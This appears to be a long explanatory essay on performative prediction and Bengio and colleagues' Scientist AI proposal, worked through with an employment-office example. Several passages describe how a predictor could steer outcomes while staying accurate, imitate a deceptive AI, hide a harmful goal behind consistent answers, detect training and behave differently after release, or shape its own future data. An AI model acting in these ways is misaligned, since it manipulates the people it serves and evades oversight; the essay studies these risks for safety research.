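Setting an answer is different from learning what the answer was. Suppose the office's forecasts of 0.9 mostly went to applicants who had already asked for A's timetable. Most of those applicants then chose A, partly because they were keen before they saw the forecast. Learning that an applicant received a 0.9 is therefore evidence that she was already keen on A. If we set her forecast to 0.9 ourselves, we learn nothing about her past and can only change what she does next. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor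 to learn this distinction, so that a "do" in a question changes its estimates of the future but not of the past.

In the office example, asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast gives a single number, 0.3, while asking what would happen after each possible forecast q gives the curve 0.3 + 0.5q.

All the points on the curve can be true at once because each has a different condition. The Predictor therefore has one right answer to each question and no choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. But the applicant sees only one forecast. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose it by looking for a fixed point, which here is 0.6.

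This works only if the curve is accurate, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accuracy "remains an open problem". Suppose the Predictor underestimates how strongly applicants react and puts the curve at 0.3 + 0.4q. The scaffold then releases 0.5, but 55 per cent choose A.

The office can check only the part of the curve that it uses. If every applicant sees 0.6, nobody finds out what would have happened at 0.9. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes a conditional forecast's correctness under conditions people can observe from its correctness under conditions they cannot. Rubi and Johannes warn that without a check on the unobserved conditions, training may favour imagined worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones.

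Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. That would teach the Predictor that forecasts can change behaviour, though applicants may not react as people do in an artificial experiment. The office could measure the curve directly by showing applicants randomly chosen forecasts, but that would mean misleading many of them.

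### An answer that reading makes false

If the office publishes the 0.3, 45 per cent of applicants choose A. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that anyone who asks what would happen if the answer were not read already knows they will read it, so the answer "describes the wrong world". Armstrong's *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, concedes that a counterfactual oracle's answer might have no real meaning for its users.

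The objection does not apply when readers cannot affect the outcome, such as whether it will rain. It also matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. For example, a town could ask how many people a flood would kill if nobody saw the forecast, and learn what it has to prevent.

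Even if applicants never see the 0.3, it can influence them if the office uses it for planning. For example, a manager might respond by cutting the number of places on A. The office would therefore have to ask what would happen if nobody acted on the answer, and the number would then no longer describe an office that uses it.

### Premises that are hard to believe

A conditional probability is the probability that the event and the premise are both true, divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. Suppose the Predictor's data imply that the office publishes every forecast. The question "How likely is she to choose A, given that nobody reads this forecast?" then has no defined answer. The early plans for Scientist AI treated this as a safety problem, because a system free to give any answer could use that freedom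 to influence people, and proposed rejecting questions with impossible premises, and possibly those with very improbable ones.

Asking a model to assume something improbable creates a different risk. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) considers a language model that receives some observations and predicts what else would be true in a world that contained them. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor. If the model is told that they have ignored one, it may infer that something strange has happened, such as a deceptive AI already taking control, and then predict what that AI would write.

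Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to there being a hidden AI that would fake a record saying nobody read the answer. If such records otherwise appear once in a million cases, seeing one makes the hidden AI about 99 per cent likely. If the office really hides one answer in 100, seeing such a record makes the hidden AI only about 1 per cent likely. Making erasures very rare therefore makes the record less credible, in addition to slowing training.

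Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. An ignored answer would then be less surprising, although the model may still treat a hacked generator as a possible explanation. A "do" question avoids this inference in principle, because its premise is set from outside and needs no explanation.

A model may also assign some probability to its data coming from a simulation, perhaps one run by a future AI to influence the model's predictions. A conveniently timed random number would raise that probability. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that careful wording can solve this, since anything the question mentions could also happen in a simulation. They would prefer a model that treats its data as coming only from particular physical sources, but they do not know how to guarantee such a model.

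The same problem arises when people ask a language model for exceptional work. In 1990, a superb game of chess was most likely played by two great human players, but by 2022 it was most likely played by a computer. A model asked to continue a brilliant research paper may likewise predict that an AI wrote it, and if it predicts that the AI is malicious, it may produce text designed to manipulate the reader. The model needs no goal of its own to do this. Scientist AI's Predictor gives probabilities instead of writing text, which leaves less room for such imitation.

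### Other predictors that people still read

Hiding one system's answer does little if people can read another's. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast the price of computer chips. Each oracle makes its forecast as if nobody will read it, but takes into account that people will read the other one.

Suppose two employment offices serve the same applicants, and an applicant who sees only one forecast reacts to it as before. If the second office publishes 0.3, the first oracle's correct answer is 0.45. The second oracle's correct answer is then 0.525, and the two keep adjusting until both forecast 0.6, the self-fulfilling value, even though neither can influence the cases on which it is scored. To get back to 0.3, the offices would have to use the same random draw to decide when to hide their forecasts, so that both are hidden at once.

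One office can cause a similar problem by rewording a question until it gets a visible answer. Assuming that the oracle does not exist also fails, because people in that world would want to build one. Rubi and Johannes conclude that we must assume oracles cannot exist at all, and nobody yet knows how to train for that. Such a world may also be too unlike ours to be useful. They suggest imagining a world where a simple oracle that gives fixed probabilities replaces the real one. If the simple oracle always gave 0.5, the office's answer would be 0.55. This is wrong for an applicant who reads it, but it leaves nothing to adjust.

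Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking only about the past, which no answer can change. But a model that has information about its own existence may skew its account of the past towards events that lead to its creation. They think it will probably be necessary to ask about worlds with no powerful AI.

### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

The scaffold's search for a matching forecast can find several, such as 0.3 and 0.9 for the applicants who ignore any forecast below 0.5. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* says that "choosing among them is an act", and its title suggests avoiding the choice by returning a set of answers, though applicants would still react to whatever set they saw.

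There may also be no forecast that matches the choices people make after seeing it. If 80 per cent of applicants choose A when the forecast is below 0.5, but only 20 per cent when it is 0.5 or higher, every forecast is wrong by at least 30 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release the forecast with the smallest mismatch.

When several forecasts match, they require it to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention picking the prediction that commits least about the future, a rule that ignores consequences.

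These rules can give different answers. In the newspaper and bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all turn out to be accurate. If committing least means staying closest to even odds, the neutral rule gives 60 per cent, which makes a run six times as likely as the 10 per cent forecast would. Minimising harm gives 10 per cent, but only because someone has decided that a bank run is the harm to avoid.

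The guardrail can still block the chosen forecast. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its test assumes withholding a forecast is the cautious option, which would not be true of a flood warning. They also note that many forecasts, each acceptable to release by itself, could together have a serious effect.

Avoiding harm may not determine which forecast to release for courses A and B, since neither course is dangerous. The office's director might tell the scaffold to prefer whichever forecast leads to more satisfied applicants. The scaffold would then release 0.9 instead of 0.3, because applicants are easier to satisfy with course A. The Predictor would have answered every question honestly, and the preference for A would be in the scaffold's code, where an auditor could find it.

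## Training on frozen data so that consequences never count

Leaving such preferences to the scaffold makes sense only if the Predictor has none of its own. Bengio and colleagues try to ensure this through *consequence-invariant training*, which never rewards, ranks or selects a Predictor for the effects of its released answers.

### A fixed dataset and a single target

The dataset stays the same throughout training. The employment office might use its records up to the end of last year. Those records cannot include what applicants do after seeing the Predictor's forecasts, so the Predictor cannot improve its score by changing what they do. To use later observations, the office has to train a new Predictor on a larger dataset.

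Software first separates facts from claims that people made, a step called *contextualization*. Only measurements, program outputs and proved statements count as facts. The enrolment figures for course A might count as facts, while "Students love course A" would become "The office's brochure said in March 2024 that students love course A".

The Predictor still has to estimate whether students really do love A. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain why the brochure says they do, and these must include the claim itself. Another might be that the office receives a fee for each enrolment. Suppose the probability that students love A starts at 0.5, and the brochure would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. Reading the brochure then raises the probability only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53.

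In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio applied the same reasoning to people who say the Earth is flat. No matter how many people say it, a shared false belief explains their statements better than a flat Earth does, because the false belief is also consistent with everything else we know about the planet.

The training objective, J, measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the Bayesian posterior. It is zero for the posterior and positive for any other set of answers. The prior and the dataset determine the posterior, so the right answers are fixed before any applicant sees a forecast. Bengio and colleagues state the conditions J must meet but give no formula for it.

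### What developers may not reward

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. Consequence-invariant training keeps developers from scoring a Predictor on events it has affected, although the Predictor can still affect events.

The objective, the rule for adjusting the network, and the choice among *checkpoints* (copies of the network that developers save during training) must not depend on the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing the Predictor's answers.

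If a manager tried two checkpoints on applicants who see the forecasts and kept the one with the smaller error, she could end up with the one that exaggerates, because exaggeration can make applicants more predictable. The ban allows her to compare them only on the fixed dataset. If the applicants in that dataset chose without seeing a forecast, exaggeration only increases the error.

Developers must not keep a checkpoint on the grounds that they expect its answers to prevent harm, since that would also select answers for their effects. The guardrail is used to prevent harm instead. Training may still penalise a Predictor for *wrongly forecasting* the effects of an answer, as long as the penalty doesn't depend on whether those effects are welcome.

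The ban includes predicted effects because training could otherwise reward influence that has not happened yet. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio describes a system that predicts that biased answers might lead engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce its future errors. If training counted that predicted reduction, it would favour biased answers before the system had answered anyone.

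Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to separate learning about the past from predicting the future:

J(Q) = J<sub>past</sub>(Q<sub>past</sub>; D) + J<sub>future</sub>(Q<sub>future</sub>; sg(Q<sub>past</sub>))

Here Q<sub>past</sub> contains the answers that explain the fixed dataset D, such as an estimate of how readily applicants copy one another. Q<sub>future</sub> contains answers about what will happen after release. Training calculates a *gradient*, which shows how to adjust each network setting to reduce the loss. The *stop-gradient* operator, sg, makes that calculation treat Q<sub>past</sub> as a constant.

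When the forecast for next year does not fit the estimate of how applicants copy one another, the operator lets training correct only the forecast. Without it, training could also change the estimate, so predictions about the future would affect what the Predictor concludes from the past. The construction relies on the same causes operating before and after release, which Bengio and colleagues make a separate requirement. They have not yet shown that the construction satisfies their formal definition of invariance.

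### Exchanging one future for another

The formal definition is meant to catch preferences that are not explicit in the training code. For example, suppose two identical cafés, Red and Blue, will open beside the office after training ends. Nothing in the past indicates which will be busier, but a forecast that Red will be full might cause it to fill up.

A *consequence shuffle*, written σ, rearranges the possible futures. It must leave the past unchanged and preserve the prior probability of every event. Swapping Red and Blue in every possible future meets both conditions. Any Predictor Q then has a counterpart, σQ, which gives Q's Red answers for Blue and Q's Blue answers for Red.

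Training is consequence-invariant if, for every permitted shuffle,

P(Q → Q′) = P(σQ → σQ′),

where the arrow stands for one training step. Suppose training starts from a Predictor that treats the cafés alike. If there is some chance that the next step produces a Predictor whose forecasts fill Red, there must be the same chance that it produces the mirror image, whose forecasts fill Blue.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior also treats such futures alike. For any statements x and y,

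P(σy | σx, D) = P(σy, σx, D) / P(σx, D) = P(y, x, D) / P(x, D) = P(y | x, D).

The middle step holds because the shuffle preserves prior probabilities and does not change the dataset D, since D is in the past. Training towards the posterior therefore does not push the Predictor towards Red or Blue.

But this proof works for any prior, including an uneven one. If the prior favoured Red, exchanging the cafés would no longer be a permitted shuffle, and the posterior would pass the test while still favouring Red. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

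The definition also does not cover simply swapping courses A and B. In the office's records, 30 per cent of applicants choose A and 70 per cent choose B, so swapping them would change the probabilities. To prevent training from favouring A, the office has to rely mainly on the ban on explicit signals.

### A random walk that follows its forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a marker that moves one step left or right each turn along a line of whole numbers. The probability of a step to the right equals the released forecast, but stays between 0.25 and 0.75. Releasing any forecast within those limits therefore makes it correct.

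A Predictor could use this to steer the marker without ever being wrong. To bring the marker to +5, the Predictor would forecast a 0.75 probability of a step to the right when the marker was left of +5, and a 0.25 probability when it was right of +5.

The relevant shuffle exchanges left and right. A Predictor that treats the two directions alike must satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

at every position z. If it forecasts 0.75 at +2, it must forecast 0.25 at −2. The Predictor that steers towards +5 forecasts 0.75 at both, so it breaks the rule. At zero, the only permitted forecast is 0.5. The honest posterior gives 0.5 everywhere, provided that the prior treats all possible released forecasts as equally likely.

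Bengio and colleagues point out two limits of the example. The first is that a Predictor can steer the marker towards zero and still pass the test. Forecasts of 0.25 at +2 and 0.75 at −2, for instance, pull the marker back to the middle from either side. A Predictor can also push the marker towards +5 from the right half of the line and towards −5 from the left half. If the line stood for political opinion, forecasts could draw everyone to the centre, or drive each person to the nearer extreme, without treating left and right differently.

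The protection also depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the Predictor's questions can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. People often face choices with no neat mirror image, such as the choice between an easy course and a demanding one.

A variant closes the gap at zero by bending the line into a circle and shifting the marker by a random amount after release. No position is special now, so an invariant Predictor has to give the same forecast everywhere. The Predictor could still keep the marker drifting clockwise, but could not bring it to a chosen position.

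### The safety bound

A real Predictor will not match the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also need to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. Designers specify a harmful event, H. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing the answers that pass through the guardrail, rather than releasing nothing, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set threshold. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so raising p from 1 to 2 per cent adds about 0.7.

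Next, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Two Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior, but one may make scattered errors while the other's errors all hide the same danger. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the *enrichment factor*, the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

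probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because the dangerous share in each band after training is at most C × R, so the average over all bands cannot be higher. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. If C were a million, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

How reassuring the theorem is therefore depends on the values of C and R, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They support some of the main steps of their case better than others.

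| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior treats permitted shuffles alike | Proved, relative to the chosen prior |
| The risk is at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite |
| With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
| Developers can build a training process that meets the formal definition | Believed possible, but not shown |
| R is small | Argued from how many errors would have to fit together |
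| C is small | Argued from the absence of any signal that rewards danger |

A simpler fallback argument does not need C or R. If the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the posterior's guarded answers are safe, then the Predictor becomes safe in the limit. But it could still be dangerous before then, and people will use Predictors whose training stopped short of the limit.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

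To show why R might be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. For this to happen, the Predictor has to approve 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

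(1/100)<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

A neural network's errors are rarely independent. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that reassurance never hurts anyone might approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason. If one Predictor in 100 had learned this, about one in 100 would be dangerous, however many users there were. If the harm required three unrelated misconceptions, each found in one Predictor in 100, one in a million would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1 in 100 is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. The tiny number comes almost entirely from assuming independence, so it is not an estimate of the real risk.

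Their appendix gives a more careful geometric argument. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, only a few of which matter for H. If ten dimensions out of a million matter, an arrow in a random direction has on average only 1/100,000 of its squared length in those ten, and the probability that it has a large share there is exponentially small. But training does not produce errors in random directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors can become much less rare if they lie along directions in which the Predictor can change a great deal with little effect on its loss.

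An unintended goal could also lead a Predictor to make many errors that serve the same end. If it came to pursue H, whether by chance or through the way training generalised, it would approve every harmful reply for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a Predictor would still be rare among those with the same loss. It would also have to keep its false answers consistent with its answers to reworded and related questions, and with the Explainer's reasons, because training penalises inconsistency. They concede that a network might contain beliefs that never appear in words.

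Extreme rarity would not protect against dangerous Predictors if training selected for them. In his talk, Bengio compares them to winning strategies in the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability 10<sup>−200</sup>. Go programs still learn to win because training rewards winning. In the safety bound, this corresponds to multiplying a tiny share by an enormous C. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the ban on consequence signals, which is supposed to keep C small.

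C could still be large by accident. Bengio and colleagues propose a test that compares Predictors with similar losses and checks whether any information available to the training process, such as the gradients, distinguishes the ones that are dangerous in a stand-in scenario. If so, training could drift towards dangerous Predictors even though nobody rewards danger.

The bound is less relevant to gentle influence on preferences, because it concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. The office could steer thousands of applicants towards A with one small, consistent overstatement of how much people enjoy it. This overstatement might be an honest mistake caused by poor data, and Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from their argument.

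### What frozen data still contain

Freezing the data stops a training run from rewarding new influence, but it does not remove old influence from the records. Those records may include sales talk, pressure from parents and the remarks of earlier advisers. To forecast what applicants will choose, the Predictor has to learn how these influences change people's minds.

Contextualization is supposed to let the Predictor explain persuasion without imitating it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 version of the proposal, objects that training on human data leads back to an AI that can play a malicious character. Contextualization answers only part of this objection, because the Predictor would still be able to imitate. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate Predictor would keep enough information to reproduce an ordinary language model's predictions, since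 someone could ask it how likely a given text is to continue with a given word. The protection comes from asking the Predictor what is true instead of what a person would say.

The post also argues that a system cannot work out causes without either acting or making causal assumptions. For example, if applicants who visit A's workshop usually enrol in A, more records of the same kind would not show whether the visit persuaded them, but inviting applicants at random would.

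This seriously limits what the Predictor can learn, though not as completely as the post suggests. A fixed dataset can include experiments that other people have run, and a commenter adds that an AI can use simple assumptions, for example that causes usually come before effects. The objection is mainly about accuracy, but the guardrail can't detect a harmful answer without accurate causal estimates.

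Someone also has to choose the data. If the office surveys only people who finish A, it will miss everyone who hated the course and left. Training on those records could produce a Predictor that overrates A, even though it was never rewarded for filling the course. The framework represents how records were selected, so a Predictor might correct for the missing people, but it would need evidence that they were missing.

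Bengio and colleagues require a broad prior, such as one that favours shorter explanations, and data that nobody has selected to produce a particular effect. They think such selection would be hard to do on purpose and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave it out of their analysis. Their view is plausible for an elaborate plot but less convincing for everyday bias, which nobody has to plan.

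Sorting facts from claims raises a similar problem. If software records "Graduates of A are happier" as a measured fact when it is a line from the brochure, training treats it as true. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors occasionally and recommend checking the data and making the Predictor's answers more cautious. They specify what the sorting must achieve but have not supplied a finished method.

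### Checking the training and testing the design

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether developers had kept to the ban. Bengio and colleagues say that the formal requirement is difficult to test or certify from a Predictor's behaviour alone. An auditor would need the training code and a history of every decision about which versions to keep. An engineer who restarted training because users disliked the latest version would have broken the rule, and there might be no sign of it in the code. Searching for dangerous Predictors can prove that R is too large, but not that it is small.

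*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about Bengio's earlier work, argues that such guarantees hold only under conditions that nobody can check independently. Its main example is a 2025 theorem that limits harm only if the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. Checking this would require knowing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was meant to establish. The post presents this as a description of the remaining work, not as a refutation.

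The newer safety bound does not need that condition, but it measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, the posterior may not reflect it, and a Predictor that causes the resulting harm would then not count as dangerous. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection to combine with independent verification and operational controls.

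LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the paper proposes experiments to test them. LawZero's research page, which is not a complete list of its work, includes overviews of the design but no results from a trained Predictor.

One experiment on that page shows why behaviour during training may be weak evidence of behaviour after release. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models as they processed a sentence, either blanking out parts of that activity or adding random noise to it. The models could easily identify which sentence had been disturbed, and they could learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so the researchers discuss whether a model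 could detect that it is being trained. A Predictor that could do this might behave differently after release.

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the approach before a full-scale system exists by training an existing language model further on contextualized data, to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. They would not build the Predictor itself this way, because it must learn only from contextualized data, and an existing model has already learned to imitate raw text.

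When a listener at his talk asked which part might be hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the statements inside the system would drift in meaning. For example, "This reply is harmless" might come to mean something slightly different in the network than it does to people. He suggested checking for this by comparing how the system and an ordinary language model use such statements. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

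## Retraining on people the predictor has already changed

Frozen records go out of date as courses change and jobs disappear, so the employment office will eventually want to train on applicants who have seen its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues allow this, as long as the new records go into a larger dataset for a later Predictor.

This keeps any reward for influence out of each training run. Over many runs, however, one model's forecasts change people, those people produce new records, and the next model learns from them. This loop may change people through *passive drift*, in which each new model simply fits data that earlier forecasts have altered. Outer selection may change them more, because someone keeps whichever model did best after release. A model might also shape its successors' data on purpose. Bengio and colleagues' rules permit passive drift but forbid developers to use deployment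 results to choose future Predictors.

### Drift that nobody rewards

Before the office had a predictor, 30 per cent of applicants chose course A. A published forecast q raises the share to 0.3 + 0.5q. Suppose the office trains a new model each year on the previous year's applicants, and each model forecasts the share in its training data, without adjusting for the effect of earlier forecasts.

| Year | Forecast | Share choosing A |
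|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.5625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.58125 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The distance to 0.6 halves every year. Eventually, twice as many applicants choose A as before, even though every model accurately reflected its data and no model was rewarded for changing applicants' choices.

Under Bengio and colleagues' rule, the new dataset contains the old one, which slows the drift. If every year has the same number of applicants and the office keeps all its records, the first four forecasts are 0.30, 0.375, 0.41 and 0.44, and later ones still approach 0.6. A full Scientist AI with an accurate model of how applicants react would release 0.6 in the first year.

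The forecasts settle because applicants react only moderately; a ten-point rise in the forecast moves the share by five points. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and suitably curved and people's behaviour is not too sensitive to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For example, if 80 per cent of applicants choose A when the forecast is below 0.5 but only 20 per cent do when it is higher, retraining would give forecasts of 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and so on for ever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to many more situations by proving that low-regret learning methods also approach stability.

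A temporary event can determine where the forecasts settle. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants choose A when the forecast is below 0.5, because they ignore it, and 90 per cent choose A when it is above 0.5, because they follow the crowd. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 are then both fixed points. Retraining on ordinary records would keep the forecast at 0.3. But if an advertising campaign raised the share to 55 per cent for one year, the next model would forecast 0.55, 90 per cent would choose A, and every later model would forecast 0.9.

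### Working back to the original choice

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses loops of the same form as 0.3 + 0.5q, in which the outcome is the sum of a stable part, s, and feedback from the model, with strength β. The loop settles at s / (1 − β), which here is 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

He also shows how to recover the stable part from three successive models. The office's first three forecasts rose by 0.15 and then by 0.075, so the strength of the feedback is 0.075 / 0.15 = 0.5. Subtracting half the first forecast from the second gives 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.3, the share that would choose A without a forecast. The office can calculate this long before the loop settles, without withholding any forecasts.

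However, the method works only if the stable part and the reaction both stay constant. Suppose A becomes more attractive in the second year, and its share without a forecast rises from 0.30 to 0.33. The third model then forecasts 0.555, and the calculation puts the feedback at 0.7 and the share without a forecast at 0.24. The estimated share falls even though A became more attractive. Hardt notes that one series of models cannot separate the two causes without further assumptions when both may vary over time.

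He concludes more broadly that, with a suitable penalty on large predictions or with rescaling after each round, retraining finds the direction of the stable part even when the model's own influence is much stronger. If clicks on a platform depend 90 per cent on how the model ranks items and 10 per cent on their quality, repeated retraining eventually ranks the items by quality, although the predicted numbers are inflated.

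That holds when everybody reacts equally strongly. Suppose 20 per cent of school-leavers and 30 per cent of older applicants would choose A without a forecast, but school-leavers respond more strongly to it, with feedback of 0.7 against 0.4. The loop settles at 0.67 for school-leavers and 0.5 for older applicants, so the group that wanted A less appears to want it more. The stable part may also change over time. After ten years of forecasts, applicants may arrive having heard from brothers, sisters and friends that A is what people do. The recovered share would then describe what applicants want now, not what people wanted before the predictor.

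### Keeping whichever model did best

Passive drift stops at 0.6, but outer selection can push the forecast higher because the error after release, 0.3 − 0.1q, falls as the forecast q rises.

Suppose the office retrains every year and tries three versions on separate groups. One forecasts the share in the records, one forecasts 0.1 more and one forecasts 0.1 less. The office keeps the version with the lowest error and trains the next year's models on that version's applicants. Each year, retraining halves the forecast's excess over 0.6 and selection adds 0.1. The two effects balance at a forecast of 0.8, where 70 per cent of applicants choose A. Without retraining, selection would push the forecast to 1.0, as trial and error does.

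The comparisons don't have to be very reliable. With 100 applicants in each group, chance would often decide the result, and a forecast of 0.7 would beat one of 0.6 only about two times in three. Over many rounds, that would still move the predictor's forecasts steadily in one direction.

Krueger and colleagues tested when selection has this effect on learning algorithms. They call any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. The change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm reduces crashes and so changes later driving data. They are concerned about a learner that improves its score by causing such a change when its designers wanted it to improve by predicting better.

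They used *population-based training* for the outer layer. Many learners train in parallel, and after a set number of steps the algorithm replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The copies keep everything the originals learned, so the outer layer can select directly for behaviour that makes the future easier.

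### Two tests with a hidden incentive

In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers and is penalized by squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected error in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. (The paper's introduction swaps the two numbers, but its formal definition and results use this order.) A prediction just above 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected error in the current round. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, it also lowers the expected error in the next round by 1.

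In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates gets a reward of 0 each round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only its present reward, so it should defect every time. Cooperation is a failure here because it shows that the agent is giving up reward now to change the situation it will face later.

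A learner trained with plain gradient descent, which adjusts it step by step to reduce its current loss, passed the prediction test. A learner trained with a comparable method passed the dilemma. Learners trained with population-based training often failed both tests, particularly in large populations with frequent copying, even though the score had not changed and each learner still adjusted itself only to its present results.

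One reason is that the outer layer can account for rewards in later rounds. With a different outer layer, which added up rewards across rounds, agents again learned to cooperate, but only when it covered more than one round. Population-based training could produce cooperation even when it compared agents after every round, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is benefiting from that when the comparison takes place. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, learned to cooperate because of the same correlation in 10 of 30 runs with no outer layer, but only from a specially chosen starting point.

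The researchers' remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward now leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next, so it gains no advantage over its rivals. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to close to the level seen without an outer layer. The main exception was a population of only ten agents with copying after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

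### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which article a reader will click and puts one at the top. Everyone of the reader's type becomes more interested in that article's topic. They also return more often if the article interested them and less often if it didn't.

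The researchers designed the experiment so that readers' interests drift under any recommender, then measured whether selecting for accuracy increases the drift. Over 20 trials, a population of 20 recommenders that copied its most accurate members every ten steps became accurate faster than the same recommenders without copying. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

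More accurate recommenders might cause more drift whatever the set-up, so the researchers also compared the two set-ups at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with less drift below 60 per cent accuracy and more drift above it, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the readers' changes. These results held in variants of the simulation as long as the mix of readers started out roughly even and changed faster than the readers' interests did.

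Context swapping did not work here. It barely affected the drift under selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. The researchers attribute this to the copies of the service diverging as each acquires different readers, so that a recommender suited to one copy stops working well for the others. Two employment offices would have the same problem if their applicants had spent years adapting to different predictors.

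A real employment office would compare a handful of models a few times a year rather than run a population of a thousand agents, so the pressure would be weaker and slower. But the experiments make it hard to rely on the fact that each model, taken alone, has no incentive to look ahead.

### When users decide what the next model learns

Selection can act on data as well as on models. Image services such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and the picked images have ended up in a public dataset that developers can train on. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs after users have selected among them in this way.

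They assume that a user picks each option with a probability proportional to e<sup>r</sup>, where r measures how much she likes it. If she sees a very large number of options, the probability of an output x changes with each retraining as follows:

p<sub>t+1</sub>(x) = p<sub>t</sub>(x) × e<sup>r(x)</sup> / (average of e<sup>r</sup> over the model's outputs)

Suppose the office has a model that writes course descriptions, 20 per cent of which flatter the reader, and that flattery doubles e<sup>r</sup>. The odds of a flattering description then double every round, so the share rises from 20 per cent to 33, 50, 67 and 80 per cent. Ferbach and colleagues prove that t rounds of this have the same effect as training the original model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a penalty for departing from the original model that shrinks as 1/t. This happens even though no one computes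 a reward and the model only imitates the examples it receives. Eventually its output narrows to whatever users like most.

A developer could therefore obey a ban on choosing models by their results and still end up with a model shaped by approval, because users had already chosen which descriptions to keep. Contextualization gives a Predictor some protection because it would record only that a user kept a description, but descriptions that nobody kept would leave no record.

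Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, also let users' tastes change. After each round, those tastes move a fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs. If the model learns only from outputs that users picked, any type of output that starts with a large enough advantage can take over completely, and users' tastes then settle on it too.

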